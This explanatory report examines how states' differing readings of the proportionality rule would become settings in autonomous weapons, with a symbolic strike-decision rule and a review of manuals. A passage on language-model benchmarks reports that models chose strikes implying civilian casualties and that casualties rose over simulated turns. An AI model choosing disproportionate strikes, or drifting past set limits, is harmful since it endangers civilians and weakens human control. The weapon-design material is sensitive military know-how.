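# How national readings of proportionality in war would shape the behaviour of autonomous weapons

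## The proportionality rule and the documents that interpret it

Proportionality is a rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict and that US documents call the law of war. Commanders often know that an attack on a military target will also kill or injure civilians. The rule forbids such an attack only when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain.

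No state disputes the rule in principle, but states interpret almost every term of it differently. Officers and their lawyers have mostly used their judgement to apply their own state's interpretation, its national reading, on the battlefield. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Its developers and users have to decide in advance what it may strike and when it must hold back, so differences between national readings could lead two states' weapons to behave differently.

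Lawyers also use "proportionality" for two separate rules with their own tests, one limiting a state's right to use force in self-defence and the other limiting force in policing.

### The text of the rules

The standard wording of the proportionality rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty that codifies the rules on targeting. It prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect the resulting civilian deaths, injuries and property damage, separately or together, to be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander may not, for example, bring down an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof.

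The harm in this comparison is called incidental harm, because the attacker expects it but does not aim at it. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, an account of a 2016 expert meeting in Quebec, points out that IHL does not define military advantage or the qualifiers "concrete" and "direct". It also has no scale for weighing lives against, say, a captured hill. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes a breach of the rule a war crime in international armed conflicts, but only if the harm is "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. An attack can therefore violate AP I without being a crime under the Statute.

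The proportionality rule applies only if the target is lawful. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt (2026) insists in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure must meet both conditions. A bridge meets them while enemy tanks are crossing it on the way to the front, but may stop meeting them once the front has moved elsewhere.

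Article 57 adds a duty to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable ones. Attackers must do what is feasible to check that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or reduce incidental harm to civilians. They must also give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A unit that can hit a depot equally well at night, when the workers next door have gone home, should wait until then.

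These judgements all come before the attack, and the test is what the commander could expect. An attack may therefore be unlawful even if it kills nobody, and may be lawful even if it kills many people, provided the attacker took the required precautions and had no reason to foresee the deaths. Commanders decide on the information reasonably available to them from all sources at the time, as Gisel explains, and lawyers should not judge them with hindsight. Twelve states, among them the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made declarations to this effect when they joined AP I.

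The wording of such statements varies slightly. In the texts in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database, Australia refers to information "from all sources", Austria to information "actually available", and Belgium to relevant information that was available and that the commander could feasibly obtain. None of these wordings settles whether data that only a weapon's own sensors have collected, and no person has seen, are "available" to the commander who launched it.

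### Which states the rules bind

AP I binds its parties, which numbered 174 in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024) and 175 a year later, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark, Norway, Russia and China are all parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified. Israel, India and Turkey did not sign.

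States outside the treaty are still subject to customary law, which arises where states generally follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty (lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*). A 2005 study of customary IHL by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists proportionality as Rule 14 and treats it as binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The US Law of War Manual also includes the principle. In the extracts in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), the Defense Department says that even actions that military necessity may justify must not be "unreasonable or excessive".

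Custom has no agreed text, and the United States shows the difficulty this can cause. Charles Garraway recounts the history in Hayashi's *National Military Manuals on the Law of Armed Conflict* (2023), a collection of papers from a 2007 seminar in Oslo. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that AP I had "certain meritorious elements" but was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". For years afterwards, lawyers who wanted to know which of its provisions the United States accepted as custom relied on an article by Michael Matheson, then a deputy legal adviser at the State Department. The US Army's legal handbook for 2005 reflected Matheson's view, but then needed an errata sheet, which described that view as "overly broad" and did not replace it.

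### What a manual is, and what it is not

A military manual is a state's account of the law, written for its own armed forces. David Turns, another contributor to Hayashi, calls it "politico-legal guidance". A manual is evidence of how one state understands international law, but it does not make that law. Courts and scholars use manuals as such evidence, sometimes to the discomfort of the issuing government. No treaty requires a state to have a manual.

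Each state decides what force its manual has at home. The American, British and Canadian manuals are not binding in themselves, while Germany and Switzerland issued theirs as service regulations that soldiers must obey. Some governments also attach disclaimers. In the foreword to the British manual, the Chief of the Defence Staff and the defence ministry's most senior official call it a "clear articulation of the UK's approach", but the preface states that it "does not commit Her Majesty's Government to any particular interpretation of the law". The manual probably does represent the British position, but the government remains free to take a different view.

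Three other kinds of document are easy to confuse with manuals. One is the treaty declaration, a formal statement that a state makes to the other parties when it joins a treaty, explaining how it understands a provision. A declaration is usually a sentence or two long, but it is stronger evidence than a manual of what the state accepts as its obligation. NATO members once hoped to make common declarations on AP I and use common language in their manuals. Anthony Rogers, in his paper on the British manual in Hayashi, recalls that the allies' different approaches to ratification undermined the plan.

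Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces "when, where, how, and against whom force may be used" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They have to stay within the law and are often stricter than the law requires. Garraway gives the example of a government that rules out a weapon for political reasons. A lower-level commander then cannot authorize its use, even if that use would be legal.

Policy covers the other limits that a government sets for itself. One example is a casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs higher approval or may not go ahead. Whether a strike falls above or below that number does not determine whether it is lawful. A government can change a policy-based limit in an autonomous weapon without changing its reading of the law.

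### The national documents and their status

The table lists the main document for each state.

| State | Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Law of War Manual | 2015, revised twice in 2016 and again in 2023 | Guidance for Defense Department personnel |
| United Kingdom | Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict (JSP 383) | 2004 | Not binding; revision in progress |
| Israel | Rules of Warfare on the Battlefield | Second edition, 2006 | Manual from the army's school of military law; government statements supplement it |
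| Germany | Law of armed conflict manual (ZDv 15/2) | 1992, new edition 2013 | Service regulation |
| France | Manuel de droit des opérations militaires | 2022 | Manual of the armed forces ministry |
| Canada | Law of Armed Conflict at the Operational and Tactical Levels | 2001 | Joint doctrine, not binding |
| Australia | Law of Armed Conflict (ADDP 06.4) | 2006 | Military doctrine |
| New Zealand | Manual of Armed Forces Law, volume 4 | Second edition, late 2010s | Defence Force manual |
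| Denmark | Military Manual | 2016 | Manual for international operations |
| Norway | Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict | 2013 | Armed forces manual |
| Russia | Regulations on the application of IHL | 2001 | Defence ministry instruction |
| China | No comprehensive manual publicly known | – | Diplomatic statements, including papers on autonomous weapons |

Several of these texts are more than twenty years old. They were not written for weapons that use machine learning to choose targets, so applying the older manuals to such weapons takes some inference.

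The British text should change before long. The United Kingdom's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), a submission to the United Nations dated 26 May 2026, reports that the revision of JSP 383 was continuing but gives no publication date.

Israel's position is harder to determine. Its 2006 manual, which Gisel quotes from the ICRC's study, states that there is "no set formula" for the weighing and that it is a question of degree. The government argues its position more fully in what it publishes about particular wars. Rubenstein (2023) analysed official statements on proportionality and civilian harm from the first months of the Gaza war in *Israel's Rewriting of the Law of War* and, as the title indicates, considers that they rewrite the law. Such statements are official, but a government writes them to defend a particular operation, so they may not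 reflect a general rule.

The American manual has changed most often. An early revision, announced in *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual*, mainly rewrote the section on journalists. A second, in December 2016, covered precautions and excessive harm in more detail. According to Defence Online (2016), it also clarified that human shields and civilians working in military facilities generally remain protected civilians.

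The third revision of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, in July 2023, dealt with targeting decisions. It rewrote section 5.4.3, on assessing information, and added section 5.5.3, on verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. In *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the department called the manual "authoritative legal guidance" and highlighted its discussion of the duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

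The department does not appear to have published a later edition or withdrawn this one in 2025 or 2026, but it has changed related staffing, tools and training. Human Rights Watch criticizes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm during operations. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the department cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Corn, in *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster*, objects that junior Army commanders can now decide whether to teach the law of war.

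These are critics' accounts, and none shows that the legal text has changed. But they suggest that the manual may be a weaker guide to American conduct in 2026 than it was in 2023.

### The role of the ICRC

The ICRC is a humanitarian organization with a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL. States take its views seriously because it has worked on this law for longer than anyone else and sees its effects in the field. But it is neither a legislature nor a court, so its interpretation binds a state only if that state has accepted the same rule by treaty or through the practice that creates custom.

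In 2006 the senior lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments objected that the ICRC's study of custom relied too heavily on written material such as manuals, and too little on what armies do in operations. Garraway makes a similar but smaller complaint in Hayashi, that the study cited a booklet of about forty pages for sergeants and junior officers as a British manual. Garraway had once helped to write the booklet, which was never an authoritative statement of British law.

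ICRC publications also differ in standing. A position paper states the ICRC's own view. Gisel's report records what experts said in a personal capacity and states that it does not set out the ICRC's legal positions.

### Autonomous weapons and their present uses

The Pentagon and the ICRC define autonomous weapons in almost the same way. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) examines, covers a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, adds that the strike occurs when sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a generalized pattern such as the radar signature or shape of a type of military vehicle. Artificial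 intelligence is not required. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive does not apply to them. The British government has worked without an official definition.

The ICRC's definition does not cover autonomy in other functions, such as a drone that steers itself or locks on to a target a person has chosen, or software that only advises a human decision-maker. The Pentagon classes many such weapons as "semi-autonomous", meaning that they may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This boundary can be hard to draw. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that the operator selected them.

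In 2026, the White House ordered a review of the directive, to be completed within 90 days. That deadline had not passed in late July, and the definitions given here were in force then.

According to the ICRC, militaries now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, all of them military objectives by nature. Ship-mounted guns, for example, shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone has been able to search for and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. The ICRC also says that most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

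There are signs of wider use, but the evidence is patchy. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, though the manufacturer disputes that the weapon acted autonomously. Other systems could act alone but are not used that way. For example, the chief executive of Anduril, a US arms company, said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each strike by its Altius drone, as Just Security notes.

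Autonomy also changes when someone has to judge proportionality. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. In the ICRC's view, that person must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period in which it operates, and allow for foreseeable changes after activation. This may be manageable against a radar in an empty stretch of sea, but in a town, where an object's use can change within the hour, that person would have to settle most of the rule's contested terms before launch.

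## How a legal reading becomes a machine setting

A soldier can apply a manual to a situation its drafters never thought of, but an autonomous weapon works only from its settings, the values and rules that give effect to a national reading. Some settings are plainly matters of law, such as which targets the weapon may strike. Others look like ordinary engineering but depend on a view of the law. A blast model, for example, can help test proportionality only if someone has decided which kinds of damage to count.

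### Where the law enters the weapon

Somebody has to decide which classes of object the weapon may strike and describe each class as a target profile that its sensors can recognize. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) uses two Israeli products to show that some profiles follow the law more closely than others. The Harpy drone compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and the signal itself defines the target. A weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 bomb would compare camera images with features that its software has learned from examples. Those features are only proxies for the legal ones, so the software might classify a lorry with the right outline as a rocket launcher.

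Target recognition is never certain, so the weapon also needs a minimum level of confidence. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) suggests how software might calculate that confidence. The estimated likelihood that a person is a combatant would fall if the sensors detected a body small enough to be a child's, and rise if they detected the person launching a missile. The weapon would hold fire below the minimum, which its makers could fix or a commander could adjust before launch.

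The weapon then needs an estimate of incidental harm. The ICRC counts all direct and indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, however distant or delayed. That includes reverberating effects, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost power. A state that installs a model that covers only blast and fragments adopts a narrower reading, perhaps without meaning to.

To act on the estimate, the weapon needs a limit on harm. The simplest limit is the same maximum number of casualties for every strike. But the legal rule compares harm with military advantage, so a limit that follows the rule has to vary with the target.

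Commanders also set where and for how long the weapon may search. These limits determine how old a legal judgement can be when the weapon acts on it. The British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Sari notes that the Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target until they attack, even if it is on an approved list. A weapon that cannot receive new information after launch can probably meet that standard only if it searches briefly or looks for targets whose status hardly changes.

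An autonomous weapon must also have conditions for calling off a strike. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy abandons its attack if the target radar stops transmitting. This is probably for technical reasons, since a silent air-defence radar is normally still a military objective. To implement the duty to cancel a disproportionate attack, designers would have to add other conditions, such as breaking off when a bus drives into the blast radius.

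The table gives a typical division between what developers fix and what a commander can set.

| Setting | Fixed in design | Set for each mission |
|---|---|---|
| Target profiles | The patterns that the weapon can recognize | Which of those patterns it may strike |
| Confidence | How the software calculates it | The threshold, if it is adjustable |
| Expected harm | The model of weapon effects and the kinds of harm it covers | Data on local buildings and residents |
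| Limit on harm | Whether the limit can vary with the target | The limit for each class of target |
| Area and time | Maximum range and endurance | The search area and the duration |
| Conditions for aborting | What the sensors can detect | Extra conditions for the mission |

The division varies between weapons. The makers of the SPICE-250 bomb have said that the customer's policy and rules of engagement should determine whether it may attack a different object when it cannot find its assigned target. Two air forces could therefore buy the same bomb and give it different instructions. The American, British and Israeli governments do not appear to have published the values their forces use.

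### A decision rule in symbols

Most of these settings fit into one simple rule. Suppose that the weapon has found an object, *x*, inside its permitted area and time, and that no condition for aborting applies. It may strike only if all three of the following hold:

*c*(*x*) ∈ *K*

*p*(*x*) > *τ*

*H*(*x*) ≤ *L*(*A*), where *H*(*x*) = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The symbols have these meanings:

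- *c*(*x*) is the class to which the weapon assigns the object, and *K* is the set of permitted classes. The sign ∈ means "belongs to".
- *p*(*x*) is the probability, on the information available, that the object is a military objective. *τ* (tau) is the threshold that this probability must exceed.
- *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the expected amounts of each kind of incidental harm, such as deaths, injuries and wrecked homes. *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights that a state gives them. *H*(*x*) is the weighted total.
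- *A* is the military advantage anticipated from the strike, and *L*(*A*) is the greatest weighted harm that the state does not consider excessive for that advantage.

An invented example shows how the weight given to injuries can decide whether a weapon fires. A weapon finds a rocket launcher beside a row of houses, and the first two conditions hold. The harm model predicts an average of 0.4 deaths, 1 injury and 0.5 wrecked homes. One state weights these at 1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the total is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.75. Its limit for a launcher is 1, so the weapon strikes. In the same situation, a second state uses the same limit and the same weights for deaths and homes, but weights injuries at 0.7. Its total is 1.15, so its weapon holds fire.

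The rule's *p*(*x*) is easy to confuse with the score that recognition software produces, which covers only whether an object looks like, say, a tank. The legal definition also requires that destroying this tank offer a definite military advantage. Using expected deaths creates another difficulty, because a one per cent chance of killing fifty people and an even chance of killing one both give 0.5, and the treaty text does not specify whether commanders should treat the two alike.

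The largest difficulty is setting *L*(*A*). IHL has no scale for weighing lives against military advantage, so somebody has to supply this function by judgement, and writing it as a symbol does not make that judgement easier.

### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm, which is one side of the proportionality rule. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the American procedure, in which planners consider the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside them. The US instructions have up to five levels of analysis. Planners first look for a weapon, fuse and direction of attack that would keep civilian buildings outside the danger area. They estimate casualties only at the last level, if some risk remains.

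The estimate determines how senior the approving commander must be. It does not settle whether the attack is proportionate, because the method leaves out military advantage, which the commander still has to weigh. NATO doctrine, which British forces also use, places the estimate just before final approval when a target appears at short notice. Israel does not appear to have published a comparable method.

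Computers are well suited to much of this work. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, notes that militaries often use AI tools to help estimate collateral damage. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to an autonomous weapon doing a similar calculation on board, since the calculation uses objective data and known algorithms. Getting the data may be harder than doing the calculation. A headquarters can use several weeks of surveillance of a neighbourhood, whereas a drone has its own sensors and whatever data its users loaded before launch. Sari expects the processing capacity of autonomous weapons to remain far below that of a headquarters.

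The estimates also leave out some sources of harm. The published US method assumes that the weapon will work as designed. It does not cover secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition, or people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It mainly covers physical damage around the target, so planners would need a separate analysis to find out whether a strike on a substation will stop the pumps at a waterworks.

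A commander may know about these gaps and allow for them. If the estimate feeds straight into a decision rule, nobody allows for them unless a designer has built in a margin. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the military use of such numbers back to the Vietnam War. It warns that relying heavily on computer models could displace the judgement that proportionality needs and make civilian harm seem normal.

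### From the ethical governor to language models

The best-known early attempt to program the whole rule was the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin developed it with US Army funding and described it in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine at a safe speed.

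Arkin's governor was software between the part of a robot that proposed an action and the weapon that would carry it out. Programmers wrote the laws of war and the rules of engagement into it as constraints that either forbade lethal force or required it. The robot could fire only if at least one constraint required the attack and none forbade it. The software then searched the available weapons and ways of using them for an option that would achieve the military purpose with less harm to civilians.

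Arkin's team ran the governor in simulations, which showed that a machine could follow such constraints once it had the facts. The simulations did not show that a robot could get those facts in a real battle, where it would have to tell fighters from civilians. Humans also had to supply the military importance of the target, so the software did not work out the military advantage itself.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose writing mission plans and rules of engagement as clauses that software checks before an AI system acts, though they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Such clauses could work well for an instruction to stay inside a given area, but someone would still have to define "excessive" in a clause against excessive harm.

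*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a team of people and software has one hour to plan an operation against an air-defence network without firing on it. The simulation calculates the balance the team strikes between military advantage and the loss of civilian fibre connections. The team found a lawful balance at first, but lost it when uncertainty was high. This was partly because the model bases military advantage in part on the team's authority, and the figure for advantage fell below zero while the expected damage stayed high. The law does not link advantage to authority, so the result may reflect how the modellers defined advantage more than how proportionality works.

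Other researchers have tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, comply with the rule. Armed forces are considering these models for planning and advice, though autonomous weapons do not usually run on them. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The share of legally compliant answers ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for a small model that can run on a laptop. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations. Compressing that small model to a quarter of its numerical precision, as designers might do to fit it into a drone, cut its compliance to 7.5%.

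The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. The scoring method is a more lasting problem. Three military lawyers turned proportionality into a checklist based on past cases. Three language models, all among the nine being tested, then marked the answers against it. A single checklist can represent only one reading of the law, so a model that faithfully followed another state's reading might lose marks.

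*ARMOR 2025 (2026)*, a set of 519 questions that its developers put to 21 models, avoids this problem by requiring less of the models. One question describes an attack that will probably kill or injure 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions. It leaves open whether 15 casualties would be excessive, so a model that knows the rule can answer correctly even if it cannot apply it.

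Models differ in the strikes they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models and scored the civilian casualties implied by the strikes they chose. The average was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall concludes that a military that chooses a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Across the simulations, the average also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, although nobody had changed a limit. A state that wants its weapons to follow its own reading therefore has a reason to keep the limit outside the model, as a fixed value that the model cannot override.

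### Whether people can settle the judgement in advance

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Its firmest statement about numbers is that certain assessments "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae", but this refers to assessing whether a person is protected from attack. Its arguments about proportionality rest mainly on the need for human judgement in context, and on timing.

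The ICRC reasons that nobody has to intervene after an autonomous weapon is activated, so any human assessment the user relies on must come before activation. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, much as some treaty rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays them. On this view, the user must ensure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, which the ICRC believes is possible only if strict limits keep the number of outcomes small.

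Schmitt and Thurnher think humans can weigh civilian harm against military advantage beforehand and give the weapon a numerical limit. A commander might decide that destroying a tank justifies a certain level of collateral damage, and the weapon would not fire if the expected damage exceeded that level. They suggest that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The figure need not be exact, because the ICRC's commentary on AP I allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". If the fighting dies down and destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian deaths, the commander should not launch a weapon whose limit cannot be changed.

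This proposal keeps a human judgement in the process, so the ICRC's objection to delegation is not decisive against it. But a limit that is generally reasonable will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the weapon finds two tanks of the same type. One is firing on friendly troops, and the other has broken down far from the front and its crew has left. Both fit the profile and have the same limit, but a civilian death that might be acceptable for the first would be very hard to justify for the second. If every possible strike has to be lawful, the commander must set the limit for the least valuable object that could trigger one, which will often mean a limit of zero.

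A low limit on expected civilian harm also does not protect people whom the weapon cannot detect. If a family is sheltering in a cellar and the sensors miss them, the weapon may record an expected harm of zero and fire.

Schmitt and Thurnher also discuss limits that change during the mission. A weapon might accept more civilian harm when it finds a concentration of tanks, or less when a tank is driving away from the front. This would deal with some of the bad cases, but the weapon would then have to judge military advantage. In 2013 they doubted that machines would soon be able to do that robustly. AI has improved greatly since then, but the tests by Li and colleagues and by Drinkall do not show that it can now do so reliably.

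Sari points out a weakness in the ICRC's position. Proportionality concerns the harm and advantage of striking a particular target, and at activation there is no particular target yet, so the duty must continue after launch. If only humans may assess proportionality, and only before activation, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is not what the ICRC believes. Sari would drop the absolute bar on delegating the assessment. Article 57 makes planners and commanders responsible for these assessments, but in Sari's view it does not prevent them from using a machine to carry them out.

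Sari sees three ways to handle proportionality after launch. The weapon could send its sensor data to people who decide, which would slow it down. It could make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last option requires the least advanced technology but would make the weapon much less useful, and avoiding all damage to civilian property would still be hard.

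Commanders can sometimes judge proportionality in advance, even though Sari is right that nobody can inspect an unknown target in advance. If an area contains enemy radars and no civilians or civilian objects, a commander can know that every strike there will be proportionate without knowing which radar the weapon will hit. A weapon can pass the ICRC's test in such an area. In a crowded town, the test probably rules the weapon out, and a truly conservative limit would usually prevent it from firing.

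The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, and differ most over intermediate cases, such as tanks on a country road with occasional civilian traffic. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept a limit slightly above zero there. The ICRC would keep the weapon away, because it wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

State positions are less developed. The US manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons and does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, which leaves room for limits that a commander sets in advance. The British manual does not discuss the point, but it makes anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers, responsible for precautions. On that reading, a commander who chooses a harm limit is clearly responsible for it, but it is less clear whether an operator who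 cannot change the limit is also responsible. Israel does not appear to have published a view on whether a preset limit can satisfy the proportionality rule.

### Legal review of new weapons

States should examine these questions before they field a weapon. Article 36 of AP I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds the United Kingdom but not the United States or Israel, although the United States has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Israel has published little about its procedure. The ICRC considers reviews critical for all states, including those that have not joined AP I.

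Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and their conclusions can become settings. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon that cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. It is not unlawful in itself if its makers intend it for places without civilians, but its users must be able to confine it to those places and arguably limit how long it operates. A reviewer might therefore approve it only for a certain kind of area and a maximum duration. A commander could still use the approved weapon unlawfully by launching it where there are civilians.

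The ICRC adds that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do, which is difficult if the software keeps learning. It also holds that any modification affecting how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. That could include an update to a target library or a lower confidence threshold. Lawyers could hardly repeat the whole review each time a commander adjusts a value for a mission. It might be workable to review the full range of values that the weapon allows and lock out the rest.

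Article 36 applies to weapons a state buys from abroad as well as to those it develops. If a weapon arrives with the maker's default settings, the buyer needs to check them against its own reading of the law.

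## Which objects may be attacked, and how certain the attacker must be

A state checking an imported weapon against its own law would sensibly start with the list of permitted targets, because attackers weigh proportionality only once a target is lawful. Suppose two states disagree about whether a tanker carrying an armed group's oil is a military objective. The weapon of the state that says it is would compare the danger to the driver with the advantage of burning the oil, while the other state's weapon would not make that comparison, because tankers would not be on its list. In the previous section's notation, disputes about targets change *K*, the set of permitted classes, and disputes about doubt change *τ*, the confidence the weapon needs before it may strike.

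### Nature, location, purpose and use

Under Article 52(2) of AP I, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024) applies these terms to a fictional war. It draws on a workshop with academics and with military lawyers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the Netherlands, who spoke only for themselves. Weapons stores and command posts are military by nature. A school gymnasium becomes a military objective by use while a militia keeps attack drones in it. Purpose means intended future use, as when intelligence shows that an army will very probably start flying troops out of a civilian airport. Location covers ground that is militarily important in itself, such as low-lying land that a defender could flood to block an advance.

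One site can contain objects from different categories. At an airport, a terminal that only the army uses is military by nature, and a runway from which troop transports take off is military by use. A separate terminal that serves only civilians stays protected. A fighter jet and an airliner look different on camera, but an image of a terminal's roof does not show who is inside.

This difference matters to the ICRC because it wants people to judge every possible strike before activation. A tank will still be military equipment when the weapon finds it, but a gymnasium that held drones at noon may shelter families by evening without changing shape. The ICRC therefore argues that only objects that are military by nature have a status stable enough to judge before launch, and it has proposed a treaty rule limiting targets to those objects.

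The argument is strong for long missions, but it has two weaknesses. An object's military nature meets only half of the definition of a military objective, since destroying an abandoned tank, for example, may offer no definite military advantage. The British manual requires both halves. The US manual classes military equipment and bases as military objectives as a category, so an American designer could probably let a weapon treat anything it recognises as a tank as a military objective, while a British designer could not.

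Military use can also be steadier than the ICRC's argument implies. In Schmitt's exercise, a building that the army uses regularly remains a military objective when the army is briefly absent, and becomes civilian again only when the use ends. A weapon that flies for ten minutes could therefore probably rely on a recent report of regular military use, but one that patrols for two days could not.

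### War-sustaining objects

The widest disagreement about targets concerns "war-sustaining" objects, which help an enemy mainly by earning money. According to Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, a critique of a US Justice Department opinion, all states accept that "war-fighting" objects, such as bases and army fuel depots, and "war-supporting" objects, such as arms factories, can be military objectives. The United States differs from other states by also including war-sustaining objects, a position an Air Force pamphlet took as early as 1980.

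The US manual copies the definition in Article 52(2) word for word but interprets "military action" broadly to mean "the general prosecution of the war". An object need not bring immediate tactical gains or contribute to a specific operation. The manual's examples include the cotton that Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War to cut off the Confederacy's funds, and the drugs that coalition forces destroyed in Afghanistan. Voss (2023) notes in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* that oil refineries and power stations also appear in the manual's discussion of economic targets.

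American forces applied this view to Islamic State when they and their coalition partners attacked the group's wells, refineries, tanker trucks and cash. In 2016, Jennifer O'Connor, then the Defense Department's General Counsel, argued that oil was the group's principal source of support, that the revenue went directly to its fighters and that the group could not easily find other income. She also accepted that some sources of revenue would not qualify, because every extra link between an object and the fighting makes the military advantage less certain. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman concludes from past practice that only a "regular, indispensable, and principal source" of support for military action should count. The United States still regarded the tanker drivers as civilians, and aircraft dropped leaflets telling them to leave their trucks before the strikes.

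According to The Intercept (2025), a Justice Department opinion has more recently applied the theory to drugs on boats, treating them as military objectives because selling them raises revenue. Under that classification, the civilians on board become collateral damage, and the government can defend their deaths by pointing to the military advantage of sinking the cargo. Just Security objects that the United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels, so even a sound theory of war-sustaining objects would not justify these strikes.

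Most critics of the theory think money is too far removed from the fighting. A study group of the International Law Association warned that an enemy could see almost any civilian activity as indirectly sustaining a war. The leading manuals on naval, air, cyber and space warfare also reject the theory, though the experts on the cyber manuals did so only by a majority. The US Naval War College's own Newport Manual concedes that most states do not accept it. O'Connor's limits answer part of this criticism, because they would exclude a bakery that pays taxes. But applying them requires a judgement about an enemy's finances that outsiders can rarely check.

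Schmitt illustrates the dispute with an exercise about a captured oil refinery. An armed group sells the oil, puts the money into a central treasury, and spends about 70 per cent of it on military operations and the rest on civilian purposes. The refinery is a lawful target on the US view, but not on the ICRC's, which excludes objects that make a purely financial contribution. If the money went straight to fighting units, Schmitt would class the refinery as a military objective without relying on the US view.

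The United Kingdom, Denmark, Norway, Australia and New Zealand have accepted the treaty's wording, which mentions military action but not revenue. Just Security names no state besides the United States that recognizes war-sustaining objects as lawful targets. But the British manual reads "military action" broadly, to mean military action in general rather than one particular operation. In December 2015, British aircraft bombed the Omar oilfield in Syria, which earned money for Islamic State. Britain could perhaps defend that strike without the American theory, because the group also needed fuel for its own vehicles. Australia's manual is closer to the US text, since it allows attacks on economic targets that support military operations indirectly but effectively.

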